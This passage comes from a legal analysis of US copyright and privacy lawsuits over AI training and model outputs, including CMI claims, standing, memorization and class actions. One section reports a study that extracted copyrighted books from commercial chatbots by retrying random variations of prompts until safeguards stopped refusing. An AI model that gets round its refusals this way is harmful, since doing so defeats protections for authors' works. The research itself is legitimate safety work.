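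OpenAI has kept its recent training sets secret, so The Intercept relied on public evidence about older ones. OpenAI had published a list of the top 1,000 web domains in WebText, a training set it built from pages linked on Reddit. According to that list, WebText included 6,484 addresses from The Intercept's site, and an independent re-creation of WebText contained 5,026. A data scientist also found 2,753 Intercept articles in a re-creation of C4, a Google training set that resembled one of OpenAI's, according to the complaint. None of those articles had a copyright notice, and the vast majority lacked both author and title.

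This evidence is indirect, but Rakoff accepted it at the first stage of the case because OpenAI had the facts. The users who sued Google over Gemini had a harder time because nobody publishes a re-creation of Google's records of private email.

### Why a judge dismissed Raw Story's suit

Raw Story and AlterNet had together published more than 400,000 articles and columns. The two publishers alleged that OpenAI had removed copyright information from thousands of them and used them to train ChatGPT. They asked for damages and an injunction ordering OpenAI to remove those copies from its training sets.

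Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed *Raw Story v. OpenAI* in November 2024. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman's *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI* (2024), it was the first time a court had rejected a copyright management information (CMI) claim for lack of standing.

The publishers argued that removing CMI interferes with an author's property, much as copying does. McMahon disagreed in her *Decision and Order* because section 1202 gives an author no control over copying. OpenAI could reproduce a whole article without violating the section if it left the CMI in place. She thought Congress wrote the section to prevent fraud and misinformation in online markets. She knew of no traditional harm that resembled removing CMI from a work that the defendant then kept to itself. The publishers had not alleged that ChatGPT gave anyone an article stripped of its CMI.

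That left the risk that ChatGPT would do so in the future, which could support an injunction. OpenAI conceded that this would resemble several traditional harms, including defamation. But McMahon considered the chance "remote," given how much text ChatGPT draws on. She did not think the publishers' statistics on plagiarism by an earlier version showed a substantial risk from the current one.

She then said she thought the publishers' real grievance was that OpenAI had used their articles to build ChatGPT without paying them. She left open whether that counts as an injury, but said it was not the kind of harm that section 1202(b)(1) addresses.

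McMahon was surely right about what bothered the publishers. That alone shouldn't defeat their claim, because people often sue under whichever law is available to them. The harder problem is that removing the CMI may have made no difference to their loss, since OpenAI would still have had their articles for free if it had left the bylines in.

### Two judges in the same courthouse disagreed

Two weeks later Rakoff allowed The Intercept's very similar claim against OpenAI to go ahead. He explained why in February 2025.

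Rakoff compared the harm to an injury to property. Congress has expanded copyright many times, for example to musical compositions in 1831, and he described the CMI rule as "another stick to the bundle of property rights" that authors already had. The new rule protected the same interest as the old ones. He also rejected the argument that nobody is hurt until an article stripped of its CMI reaches the public. The Supreme Court had required disclosure in *TransUnion* because the plaintiffs relied on defamation, and a property owner doesn't have to show that anyone else saw the damage.

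Rakoff said the strongest argument from OpenAI and its co-defendant, Microsoft, was that a missing byline looks like a failure to give credit. American law traditionally didn't treat that failure as a harm, unlike the law in countries where authors have "moral rights" in their work. Rakoff replied that the injury could also closely resemble a traditional harm, and that this was enough.

If that is correct, the historical test is fairly easy to pass. Most intangible harms resemble several older ones, and the plaintiff can choose the most helpful one. The Supreme Court said the match doesn't have to be exact, and it didn't explain how to choose between two candidates. McMahon and Rakoff both applied *TransUnion* carefully to nearly the same conduct, but they reached opposite results because one thought section 1202 was about deception and the other thought it was about property.

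Rakoff didn't require The Intercept to show dissemination to establish an injury, but a similar issue arose when he considered whether it had a valid claim. The Intercept had to allege that OpenAI had reason to know that removing CMI would help someone infringe or would hide an infringement. It first said that the removal hid OpenAI's own copying, but Rakoff found it "difficult to understand" how taking CMI out of a private database could hide anything. He accepted only a second theory, that ChatGPT would reproduce articles without CMI and users would then spread them. The Intercept supported this partly with three passages that its data scientist had got ChatGPT to reproduce. A publisher without such examples could have an injury under Rakoff's reasoning and still lose on the reason-to-know requirement.

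He dismissed the rest of the case. The Intercept had no facts showing that OpenAI and Microsoft had exchanged copies of its articles, or that Microsoft had removed any CMI.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein followed Rakoff in three more suits, by the New York Times, by the Daily News and other newspapers, and by the Center for Investigative Reporting. He also stressed in his opinion for the Southern District of New York (2025) that the plaintiff's injury, not the legal claim, must have a historical counterpart. A federal judge in California had reasoned the same way a month earlier in the authors' suit against Meta.

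OpenAI then argued that removing the CMI hadn't caused the newspapers' losses, since any subscribers who canceled because ChatGPT gave them the articles would have done so with or without the bylines. Stein wrote that the possibility of the same harm occurring anyway "misses the point." He answered that removal concealed the copying, and that users might be more reluctant to use ChatGPT if they realized they could be infringing someone's rights.

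Even under the lenient standard that applies at this stage, his answer is not very convincing. OpenAI had said that the outputs in the complaints either named the newspapers' articles or came from prompts that quoted long passages from them. If so, those users already knew where the text came from, so the missing CMI hid nothing from them. The argument is stronger for ordinary users who receive a passage without asking for it, but the newspapers would need some evidence that this happens.

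### The appeal

Raw Story and AlterNet tried to amend their complaint to resemble The Intercept's. In a January 2025 filing, Raw Story (2025) said the two complaints were now largely the same, except that its own also argued unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had profited unfairly at the publishers' expense. The court refused the amendment.

By then a judicial panel had sent the New York and California copyright suits against OpenAI to Stein to handle together before trial. The publishers asked him to reconsider, and Raw Story argued that he should treat them consistently with the plaintiffs whose claims he had allowed. He refused in June 2025 and said that they could appeal, according to Moreno's *Judge Denies Raw Story, AlterNet's Bid To Revive OpenAI Suit* (2025). He had found an injury on similar facts two months before, but judges seldom reconsider a ruling unless the first judge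 overlooked an important fact or a binding decision, and another trial judge's disagreement doesn't count as either.

On appeal, the publishers asked the Second Circuit to decide whether their harm was close enough to a historical one. If it wasn't, they wanted discovery into whether OpenAI had disseminated their articles, according to *In re OpenAI Inc Copyright Infringement Litigation Raw Story Media*, a page on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The discovery request was sensible. McMahon had ruled against them partly because they couldn't point to a stripped article that ChatGPT had given to a user, and OpenAI had the records of what ChatGPT told its users.

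The key question turned out to be whether OpenAI's system duplicated the articles while removing their copyright management information (CMI). When the judges heard arguments in March 2026, one of them was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer couldn't explain this, according to Keller's *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (2026).

On December 4, 2026, the court ruled 2–1 for the publishers. Judge Richard Wesley wrote that they had plausibly alleged that OpenAI made unauthorized copies of their articles while removing the CMI, as reported in Faisal's *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (2026). Such copying is a traditional copyright injury, so the majority didn't need to choose between McMahon's and Rakoff's views of section 1202. The court vacated the dismissal and told the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint.

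Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He argued that the publishers would have suffered the same harm whether or not the CMI had stayed attached.

Suppose a law forbids filing the serial number off a bicycle, and a thief steals a bicycle and then files off its number. The owner's loss is the bicycle, and it would be just as large if the thief had left the number intact. On Jacobs's reasoning, the owner shouldn't be able to use the theft to sue over the serial number. The majority could answer that the thief acted in two steps, while OpenAI's software allegedly removed the CMI by making a new copy of the articles without it, so the same act violated the statute and injured the publishers.

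Jacobs still has a fair point. According to The Intercept's complaint, one of the two programs could have kept the author and title. If OpenAI had used that option, it would still have made a copy, and the publishers would have gained only the credit. The majority's position is easier to defend if the injury only has to come from the conduct in the lawsuit, rather than from the specific feature that made the conduct illegal. *TransUnion* requires that the defendant "likely caused" the injury, which doesn't clearly settle which test is right.

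### What the ruling leaves open

The court left "for another day" whether removing CMI is an injury by itself. That question may not matter much for web scraping, since extracting an article normally means copying it, but it could matter when a developer already has permission to hold the copy. For example, a newspaper might license its archive to a developer that then deletes the bylines. The copying would have been lawful, so the newspaper would need Rakoff's broader theory or evidence that articles without bylines had reached readers.

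The publishers also haven't shown that OpenAI broke the law. McMahon dismissed the case on standing alone and never considered OpenAI's other argument, that the complaint didn't state a valid claim. OpenAI can make that argument again once the publishers amend. The publishers will then have to explain how the removal helped or hid an infringement. The only explanation that persuaded Rakoff depended on what ChatGPT outputs.

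Fair use could also defeat the claim. If copying articles for training is fair use, it isn't infringement, so the missing CMI conceals nothing unlawful in the training process. A judge found in March 2025 that authors suing Meta had standing, but in June he ruled that Meta's training on their books was fair use on the record before him, and he rejected their CMI claim for that reason.

The appeal ruling does make it easier to sue over training without proving what a model will do next. Publishers can now point to something that has already happened, as data-breach plaintiffs did when they treated disclosure as the injury. The ruling binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, including the New York court handling the combined suits against OpenAI.

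### Getting past access controls

Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Website owners have tried to use the provision against companies that collect their pages despite measures meant to keep bots out.

A company accused of getting past a barrier could argue that doing so doesn't injure anyone by itself. On this view, a scraper that breaks through and takes nothing is in the same position as TransUnion with the alerts it never sent. The DMCA gives the argument some support because it lets only a "person injured by a violation" sue, which suggests that Congress thought some violations might injure nobody.

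Historical precedent supports both answers. A landowner can sue someone who walks across his field without damaging it, even if he wins only a nominal sum. The owner of movable property, such as a computer server, usually has to show damage or real interference with its use. A congressional committee compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to obtain a copy of a book. That comparison is closer to trespass on land, and it suggests that the break-in is itself a harm.

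The argument is weaker than it sounds for AI training, because a company that circumvents a barrier to collect training data then copies what it finds. A copyright owner could rely on that copying, as Raw Story did. Jacobs's objection would apply at least as strongly, because circumvention is more distinct from copying than the removal of copyright management information was in that case. But the circumvention made the copying possible, whereas OpenAI could have copied Raw Story's articles without removing anything.

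The argument is stronger against a plaintiff that runs a website but doesn't own the material on it, such as a forum full of users' posts. The copying injures the users who wrote the posts, and the forum would have to show a loss of its own. Extra load on its servers might be enough, or the cost of blocking a scraper that is already copying the site. Under *Clapper*, money spent to avoid a hypothetical harm doesn't count as an injury, but here the forum would be responding to a harm already under way.

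The media company Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid but doesn't block them. In December 2025 Judge Stein ruled that ignoring the file isn't circumvention, but he let Ziff Davis continue with its claim over removed copyright management information (CMI). The circumvention ruling was the first on the question in an AI copyright case, according to Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025).

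Google lost too, even though it had a real technical barrier. It sued SerpApi, which sells access to Google's search results, for getting around its anti-bot system. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the case because the system didn't protect copyrighted work in the way the DMCA requires, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. She gave Google 21 days to try to revive some of its claims. For now, website owners' main difficulty seems to be showing that the law protects their barrier.

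### Personal data

Most people have no property right comparable to copyright in facts about themselves. A patient who writes an email about her illness probably owns the copyright in the email, but nobody can own the fact that she is ill. If a company trains a model on her medical records, she has to compare her harm to an older kind of privacy violation to show an injury.

The Supreme Court listed two especially relevant traditional harms in *TransUnion*, disclosure and intrusion. Disclosure has helped victims of data breaches, but it requires an outside recipient. Intrusion, which means prying into someone's private affairs, fits training better because it requires no recipient.

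*Thele v. Google* (July 2026) shows how hard it can be to allege an intrusion by an AI system. Google had once asked users to opt in to Gemini as one of its "Smart" features, but the plaintiffs said it later switched Gemini on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Thomas Thele said he had received no notice and given no consent, and he wanted to represent every affected account holder in the United States, according to the National Law Review. He listed the kinds of information Gemini could find in people's messages, including medical information, finances and political views, but did not identify specific messages he had sent or received while the setting was on.

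Judge Noel Wise held that Thele and his fellow plaintiff had failed to show that Gemini had harmed them, as Reuters reported in *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). According to Inside Class Actions' summary of the ruling, plaintiffs must allege facts showing that an AI tool actually accessed or used their data, not just that it could. Wise dismissed the amended complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to try again, according to Mealey's *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (2026).

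She also rejected their request for an injunction. An injunction is harder to justify when users can turn a feature off, as they could here, because someone who knows about the setting and can change it in a minute will struggle to show that he needs a court's protection. But turning the feature off doesn't affect data that a company has already collected, and it doesn't help people who never learn that the setting exists.

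The ruling is reasonable for a person whose messages Gemini never accessed. He can complain only about a default setting, and he resembles the members of the *TransUnion* class whose credit reports were never sent to third parties. But he may have no way to find out whether Gemini accessed his messages. Raw Story could look for its articles in public copies of training sets, while a Gmail user would need Google's internal logs. A better complaint might describe a particular email that Gemini had summarized or used to answer a question. That would show that Gemini had accessed the message, but not that Google had used it for training.

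Plaintiffs have done better when they could say what the software had made from their data. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), Illinois users objected that Facebook had used facial recognition software on their photos to create a "template" of each face without their consent. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that creating the template invaded their privacy. They didn't have to show that Facebook had shared the template or that a thief had misused it. Facebook later settled for $650 million. The decision predates *TransUnion*, but it relied on intrusion, which still counts as an injury under *TransUnion*.

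In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), another federal judge in California let a case proceed over calls to the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu. The callers said that Google's AI software had listened in. Google argued that it hadn't used the calls for its own purposes, and the judge replied that the ability to do so was enough under the state's wiretapping law. This doesn't contradict *Thele*, because the two judges were answering different questions. The callers alleged that the software had processed their own conversations and were uncertain only about what Google could do afterward, while Thele was uncertain whether Gemini had processed anything of his at all.

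Even proof of access might not be enough to show an injury. Email providers already scan messages to filter spam, and few people would call that an intrusion. Google could argue that Gemini is just another program reading text already on its servers, with no person looking on. But a language model can infer from someone's messages that she is pregnant or looking for a new job, which a spam filter doesn't do. Courts will probably have to decide whether the injury lies in a machine reading the data or only in what it infers or reveals.

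In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit indicated that whether collecting someone's data injures them depends on what the data contains. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, a visitor to a pet supply website complained that Microsoft's software had recorded her clicks and movements. The court found no injury because she hadn't identified anything embarrassing or otherwise private that the software had collected. Under that approach, a user whose bank records ended up in a training set would have a much better case than one whose shopping list did.

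Plaintiffs can also sue over what the company gained. In a 2020 case about Facebook's tracking of people who had logged out, the Ninth Circuit allowed users to sue for a share of the profits from their data even if they had lost nothing themselves, because California law gave them a right to those profits. Applied to AI training, this theory would address what McMahon thought was Raw Story's underlying complaint, that a company had used people's material without paying for it. It's doubtful how much of the 2020 ruling survives *TransUnion*, since the Supreme Court has now said that a legal right to money doesn't by itself create an injury. Even if the theory survives, it may be available to people whose emails a company trains on but not to publishers whose articles it uses, because Stein held in the Ziff Davis case that federal copyright law displaces unjust enrichment claims over training.

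## When does the chance that a model will repeat your work support a lawsuit?

A developer copies a work when it collects training data, and the trained model may copy the work again for its users. The owner can sue over the first copy because it already exists. The later copies are a probabilistic harm, since nobody outside the company knows which works the model will repeat, or how often. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit accepted that this risk gave a group of programmers standing, but ruled against them because the law they sued under did not cover what the model did.

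### How researchers measure memorization

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities and makes some passages so probable that the model can recite them, which is called memorization. Nobody can read a memorized passage directly in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so researchers usually demonstrate memorization by extraction, which means prompting the model until it outputs the passage.

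The standard test for memorization takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (roughly 40 words). Earlier studies mostly recorded a yes or a no for each passage and reported an average over the training data. An average is of limited use in a copyright case, where the owner has to show copying of a particular work. Recording only a yes or a no also ignores that a model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the passage once and something else the next time.

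*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely a model is to produce each passage of a given book by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's 50 tokens. If each token has a 90 percent chance, the whole passage has a chance of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. The paper counts a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. A model is very unlikely to assign such high probabilities to 50 tokens in a row if it has not memorized the text.

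They repeated the test every ten characters through each book, or about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. They applied it to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of that novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the rest.

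Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the start of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If it refused, they tried random variations of the request, with scrambled word order or numbers in place of letters, until one got through. Then they kept asking for more. For the Harry Potter novel, their best runs produced these results:

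| Model | Variations tried before one worked | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The shares count only long stretches of text that match the book almost word for word.

These figures are weak evidence about a typical book, because the researchers mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized and used the settings that worked best for each model. Even so, most of their attempts on eleven books still under copyright recovered 10 percent or less. All four models are also now old. The study does show that safeguards did not reliably prevent extraction, and some systems were still vulnerable three months after the researchers warned the companies.

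An author can test an open-weight model fairly easily, because one pass through the model gives the probability that it will produce a given passage. To test a closed model, the author has to prompt it perhaps thousands of times and count how often the passage appears, or get the company's records in discovery.

### Small chances and many prompts

If each prompt independently has probability p of producing a passage, the chance that none of n prompts produces it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one copy is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 0.1 percent threshold, 1,000 prompts produce at least one copy about 63 percent of the time.

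| Chance per prompt | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

This works only if the prompts are independent. A model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so trying a prompt a thousand times is no more likely to reproduce the work than trying it once.

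The study's probabilities also assume that the user has typed in the 50 tokens just before the passage. Hardly anyone does that by accident, and an ordinary question about a novel is probably much less likely to produce the same text. But the study counted only exact copies. Cooper and colleagues report that in later work they could often get a nearly identical version on the first try, even when the chance of an exact copy was around 0.1 percent. That figure could therefore be much too low for a court that treats a nearly exact copy as a copy.

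### Which probability should matter?

For an injunction, the most relevant figure is the chance that the model will reproduce this plaintiff's work for at least one user during the period the injunction would cover. The chance per prompt, which is tiny for almost any work, doesn't measure the plaintiff's own risk, though a developer would probably prefer that the court use it. Neither does the chance across all works and users, which a plaintiff would prefer because a popular model will almost certainly repeat something to someone.

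Even for the same model, that figure depends heavily on what people type. Suppose a service answers a billion prompts a day, and one in ten million contains the lead-in to a passage that the model completes 0.1 percent of the time. The service would receive 36,500 such prompts a year and produce about 36 copies of the passage. If only one prompt in 100 billion contains the lead-in, the service would receive about four such prompts a year, and the chance of even one copy that year would be about 0.4 percent.

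The risk can be added up over all users because it falls on the same copyright owner, who is injured whichever user receives the copy. This differs from *Summers*, where the Supreme Court refused to combine small risks that fell on different members of an organization. The copyright owner is more like a homeowner beside a golf course, who doesn't have to name the golfer who will break her window, even though any single shot is unlikely to do it. McMahon thought ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat Raw Story's articles because of how much text the model draws on. That is a better reason to expect a low chance per prompt than a low total across all users.

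To get damages, the plaintiff needs copies that the model has actually made. The company's logs might contain them, and a random sample could give a decent estimate of their number. If 20 million sampled conversations contained no copy of a work, the true rate would very likely be below about 1 in 7 million. But 10 billion conversations could still include as many as 1,500 copies.

### The GitHub case: an injunction but no damages

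GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts code that programmers share publicly, often under licenses that let anyone reuse it as long as the author's name, the copyright notice and the license terms stay with it. Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on billions of lines of this code. The programmers who sued said that Copilot reproduced licensed code without those details. Their main federal claim was under section 1202(b), the rule against removing copyright management information (CMI). They did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement.

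Judge Jon Tigar of the Northern District of California first ruled on standing in May 2023, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2023). The programmers' complaint gave several examples of Copilot copying licensed code, but none of that code was theirs, so they could not seek damages. They argued that Copilot had so many users that it was a "virtual certainty" that it would output any particular plaintiff's code. Tigar replied that this likelihood could not support damages for past harm, though it might support an injunction.

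He then found that the programmers did face a substantial risk, which he defined as a "realistic danger" of direct injury. Copilot had trained on every public GitHub repository, and it had reproduced well-known code when given related prompts. GitHub's own research had found that Copilot repeated training code about 1 percent of the time. The programmers also alleged that the companies had changed Copilot to stop it from outputting license text or copyright notices, so any of their code it copied would lack both.

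The 1 percent figure covers everyone's code, so it's weak evidence about these programmers' code. Imagine that Copilot makes 100 million suggestions and a million of them match training code. If each match were equally likely to come from any of a million programmers, each programmer would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one match. But a function that thousands of projects have copied is probably much more likely to appear than an obscure script, and the plaintiffs didn't say in their complaint which kind they had written.

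GitHub and Microsoft objected that the programmers should have to explain what their code did, how often it appeared on GitHub, and how likely a user was to enter a prompt that matched it. Tigar thought this was too much to require so early in the case, when only the companies knew how Copilot worked. That seems right for a first hearing, but at trial the programmers would have needed evidence about their own code.

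The programmers suggested in their briefs that training on their code was itself an injury. Tigar refused to consider this because the complaint described only harm from Copilot's output.

### Can you injure yourself by testing the model?

The programmers revised their complaint and added a fifth plaintiff. Three of them, Does 1, 2 and 5, had now tested Copilot on their own code, much as researchers do in an extraction test. Doe 2, for example, entered the first few lines of a function and got back the rest with only cosmetic differences.

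The companies cited *Clapper*, where the plaintiffs had spent money to avoid surveillance, and said that the three programmers had manufactured their injury. They also doubted that any real user would enter such prompts and pointed out that the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced any of the copies before the lawsuit.

Tigar rejected all three arguments in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He said that an injury can be real even if people bring it on themselves, and cited two Supreme Court cases. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a Black woman who did not want an apartment asked about one to test whether the company discriminated, and it falsely told her nothing was available. She could sue because the housing law gave everyone a right to truthful information. In *FEC v. Cruz* (2022), Senator Ted Cruz's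 campaign triggered a limit on repaying his campaign loans so that he could challenge it.

Tigar also rejected the other objections. He wrote that standing doesn't require proof that ordinary users would enter the same prompts, and that the date of the original lawsuit didn't matter because the amended complaint had replaced it. He therefore allowed Does 1, 2 and 5 to seek damages, but not Does 3 and 4, who had no examples of their own.

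The comparison with *Havens* is imperfect. The woman in that case received false information, which was exactly what the law forbade. Doe 2 received his own code without his name on it, and he already knew who had written it. Nobody else saw that copy, and most of the class in *TransUnion* lost for the same reason. He could answer that copyright gives him control over copying even when nobody else sees the copy, but his claim was about the missing CMI. It would also be strange if a plaintiff could increase his damages by generating the same output again.

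A test like Doe 2's is much better as evidence of what Copilot does for other people. It is stronger evidence of a future copy than the 1 percent figure, because it involves the plaintiff's own code. It is also a good reason to let him search the company's logs for copies that reached strangers. Without such tests, programmers would have little chance of learning that Copilot had given out their code, since a stranger who receives it without a name attached has no reason to contact them.

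### Does the copy have to be identical?

In the same order that gave the three programmers standing for damages, Tigar dismissed their section 1202(b) claim. He agreed with the companies that CMI can be "removed" only from an identical copy of a work. The programmers had said in their complaint that Copilot's output was "even more often" a modified version than a verbatim one, and their own examples contained small changes.

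The identicality requirement could greatly lower the probabilities. A model that almost always produces a passage with one word changed may produce the exact passage only once in a thousand tries. Renaming a variable doesn't make code new in any useful sense, yet under an identicality rule it would defeat the claim. The argument for the rule is that short pieces of code often look alike because there are only a few sensible ways to write them. Without some limit, anyone who independently wrote a similar function might be accused of removing a stranger's copyright notice.

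Tigar later dismissed the claim for good. *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) reported that on September 27, 2024, he allowed the programmers to appeal that ruling before the rest of the case ended. Groups representing authors and publishers filed a brief supporting the programmers. Technology trade groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and law professors supported the companies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*.

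### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on September 16, 2026. But according to the court staff's summary, the three judges agreed that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. An appeals court has therefore accepted that the chance of a model repeating someone's work can be enough to give that person standing to sue in federal court.

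The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* lost because of how the court interpreted the statute. Judge Miller (2026) wrote that section 1202(b) applies when someone removes or alters copyright management information on a copy of an existing work. By the programmers' own account, Copilot instead creates "new works that never contained that information." Output that resembles the original and lacks the author's name doesn't by itself violate the section.

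This is a different test from identicality. Similar output can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed copyright management information (CMI), according to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that had filed a brief for the companies. But an exact copy does not seem to be enough to show removal if the model generated it afresh, just as a person who recites a poem from memory and forgets to name the poet hasn't removed the name from anything.

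The programmers also had an "input" theory, about what the companies did with the code before or during training. The judges refused to consider it because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not made clear in time that they wanted to pursue it. Tigar had noticed a similar gap in their complaint in 2023. The appeal ruling therefore doesn't protect a developer that strips CMI from its training data, which is what Raw Story accuses OpenAI of doing. The appeal also didn't cover the programmers' two claims for breach of contract.

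Other defendants began to use the decision immediately. The next day, Anthropic sent it to the California judge hearing a suit by music publishers, who also have a CMI claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is harder to apply to a model that has memorized a whole file, including the license at the top. If a filter then deletes the license from the output, that looks more like removing the license from a copy than failing to reproduce it. The programmers made a similar allegation, that the companies had changed Copilot to stop it from printing license text. Whether such filtering counts as removal may depend on whether the model contains a copy of the file.

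### Does the model itself contain a copy?

If a model contains a copy of a book, the author doesn't have to predict what the model will output. The copying has already happened, as it had when OpenAI collected Raw Story's articles. Within a week in November 2025, two European courts considered whether a model contains copies of works and reached opposite results.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no good evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On November 4 the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as model weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store any of Getty's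 photographs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT would recite in response to simple requests. On November 11 the regional court held that the lyrics were present in OpenAI's models and that both the memorized versions and the outputs infringed copyright. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who prompted them. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, when Ahmed and colleagues published their study.

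The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could show the judges that the model output its members' lyrics, while the London court decided its case on the basis that Stable Diffusion's weights held no copies. Measurements by Cooper and colleagues suggest that both answers can be right about the same model, depending on the work. Llama 3.1 70B contains nearly all of one famous novel and, as far as anyone can tell, very little of many others. A court would have to decide separately for each work whether the model contains a copy.

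American courts have not settled when the chance that a model will repeat a work supports a lawsuit. US copyright law covers works in a form from which people can perceive or reproduce them, "either directly or with the aid of a machine." A novel that a model recites from its first few words seems to fit that description. The case is much less clear for a passage that appears once in ten million attempts. A model gives nearly any short text some tiny probability, including text it has never seen, so there has to be a threshold somewhere. Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1 percent to be confident that a passage was memorized, and they say the law might need a different threshold.

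American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, as they have done with bootleg DVDs. Destroying an entire model because it has memorized a few novels would be extreme, and a judge might well prefer to require a filter on its output. But a filter works only while the developer controls the model. An injunction against the developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, so these models are the hardest to fix, even though they are the easiest to test for memorization.

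Patients whose medical records a model has memorized are in a weaker position than novelists, because they don't own the facts in those records. If the model is closed, they resemble the people in *TransUnion* whose credit files stayed inside the company. If the developer publishes the weights, the records are closer to stolen data on the dark web, although a stranger might need the beginning of a record to extract the rest. The programmers' method would help a patient find out whether a commercial chatbot has memorized her record, but she would first have to type part of it into the chatbot.

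## Can many small or uncertain harms be joined in one class action?

In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion class settlement for authors and publishers whose books the AI company Anthropic had downloaded from pirate websites. Five weeks later, another judge refused to certify a class of people who said Google had tracked them with cookies in 2011. Each company had allegedly done the same thing to a huge number of people. In the Anthropic case, a list of the books made it possible to identify the copyright owners, but the people suing Google had no reliable way to show who had been tracked.

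A class action matters most when each loss is small. Filing a federal lawsuit costs about $400 before lawyers' fees, so nobody would sue alone over the $3 loss in the finance service example.

### What Rule 23 requires

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. Its four basic requirements are numerosity (too many members to join individually), commonality (a shared central question), typicality (named plaintiffs whose claims resemble those of the class) and adequacy (fair representation, without serious conflicts of interest).

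AI harms usually meet the first requirement easily. The rest of the test depends on what the plaintiffs want.

Plaintiffs seeking a class-wide injunction must show that the defendant acted in a way that affects the whole class, so that one order would help every member. The judge doesn't have to work out what each member lost, which makes such a class a good fit for harms that haven't happened yet. But a class can't add its members' small risks together, so at least one named plaintiff must personally face a substantial risk.

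Plaintiffs seeking damages must show that the common questions outweigh the individual ones (predominance) and that a class action is better than the alternatives. Class members must receive notice and a chance to opt out, and the result binds those who don't.

A judge can also certify a class for a single issue, such as whether a company's training was fair use, and leave the members to prove everything else separately. That could help a publisher with a large claim, but it is little use to someone who lost $3, because she would still have to bring her own case to collect the money.

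### What the Supreme Court has blocked

*Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) is the most relevant precedent for harms that have affected only some of the people at risk. A group of 20 asbestos companies had agreed to settle future claims together. The class covered hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, who had been exposed to the companies' asbestos at work or through a family member and had not yet sued. Some had cancer, and others were healthy and might remain so.

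The Supreme Court rejected the class because the members had too little in common. They had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, and some of them smoked. Their interests also conflicted, because sick members wanted generous payments immediately, while healthy ones wanted a fund that would still have money decades later. The justices also doubted that any notice could be good enough for people who might not know they had been exposed.

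A class of patients whose medical records a model has memorized could face the same conflict. Patients whose records strangers have already extracted would want money now, while the rest would want the company to set money aside in case theirs are extracted later. Separate subclasses with their own lawyers might solve that problem, but each patient's injury would still depend on what the model had revealed about her.

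*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) made commonality harder to show. About 1.5 million women accused Wal-Mart of paying and promoting them less than men. The company left most of these decisions to local managers. The Supreme Court held that the women needed a common question whose answer would settle a central part of every claim "in one stroke." They had no such question because they could not show that thousands of managers had discriminated for the same reason.

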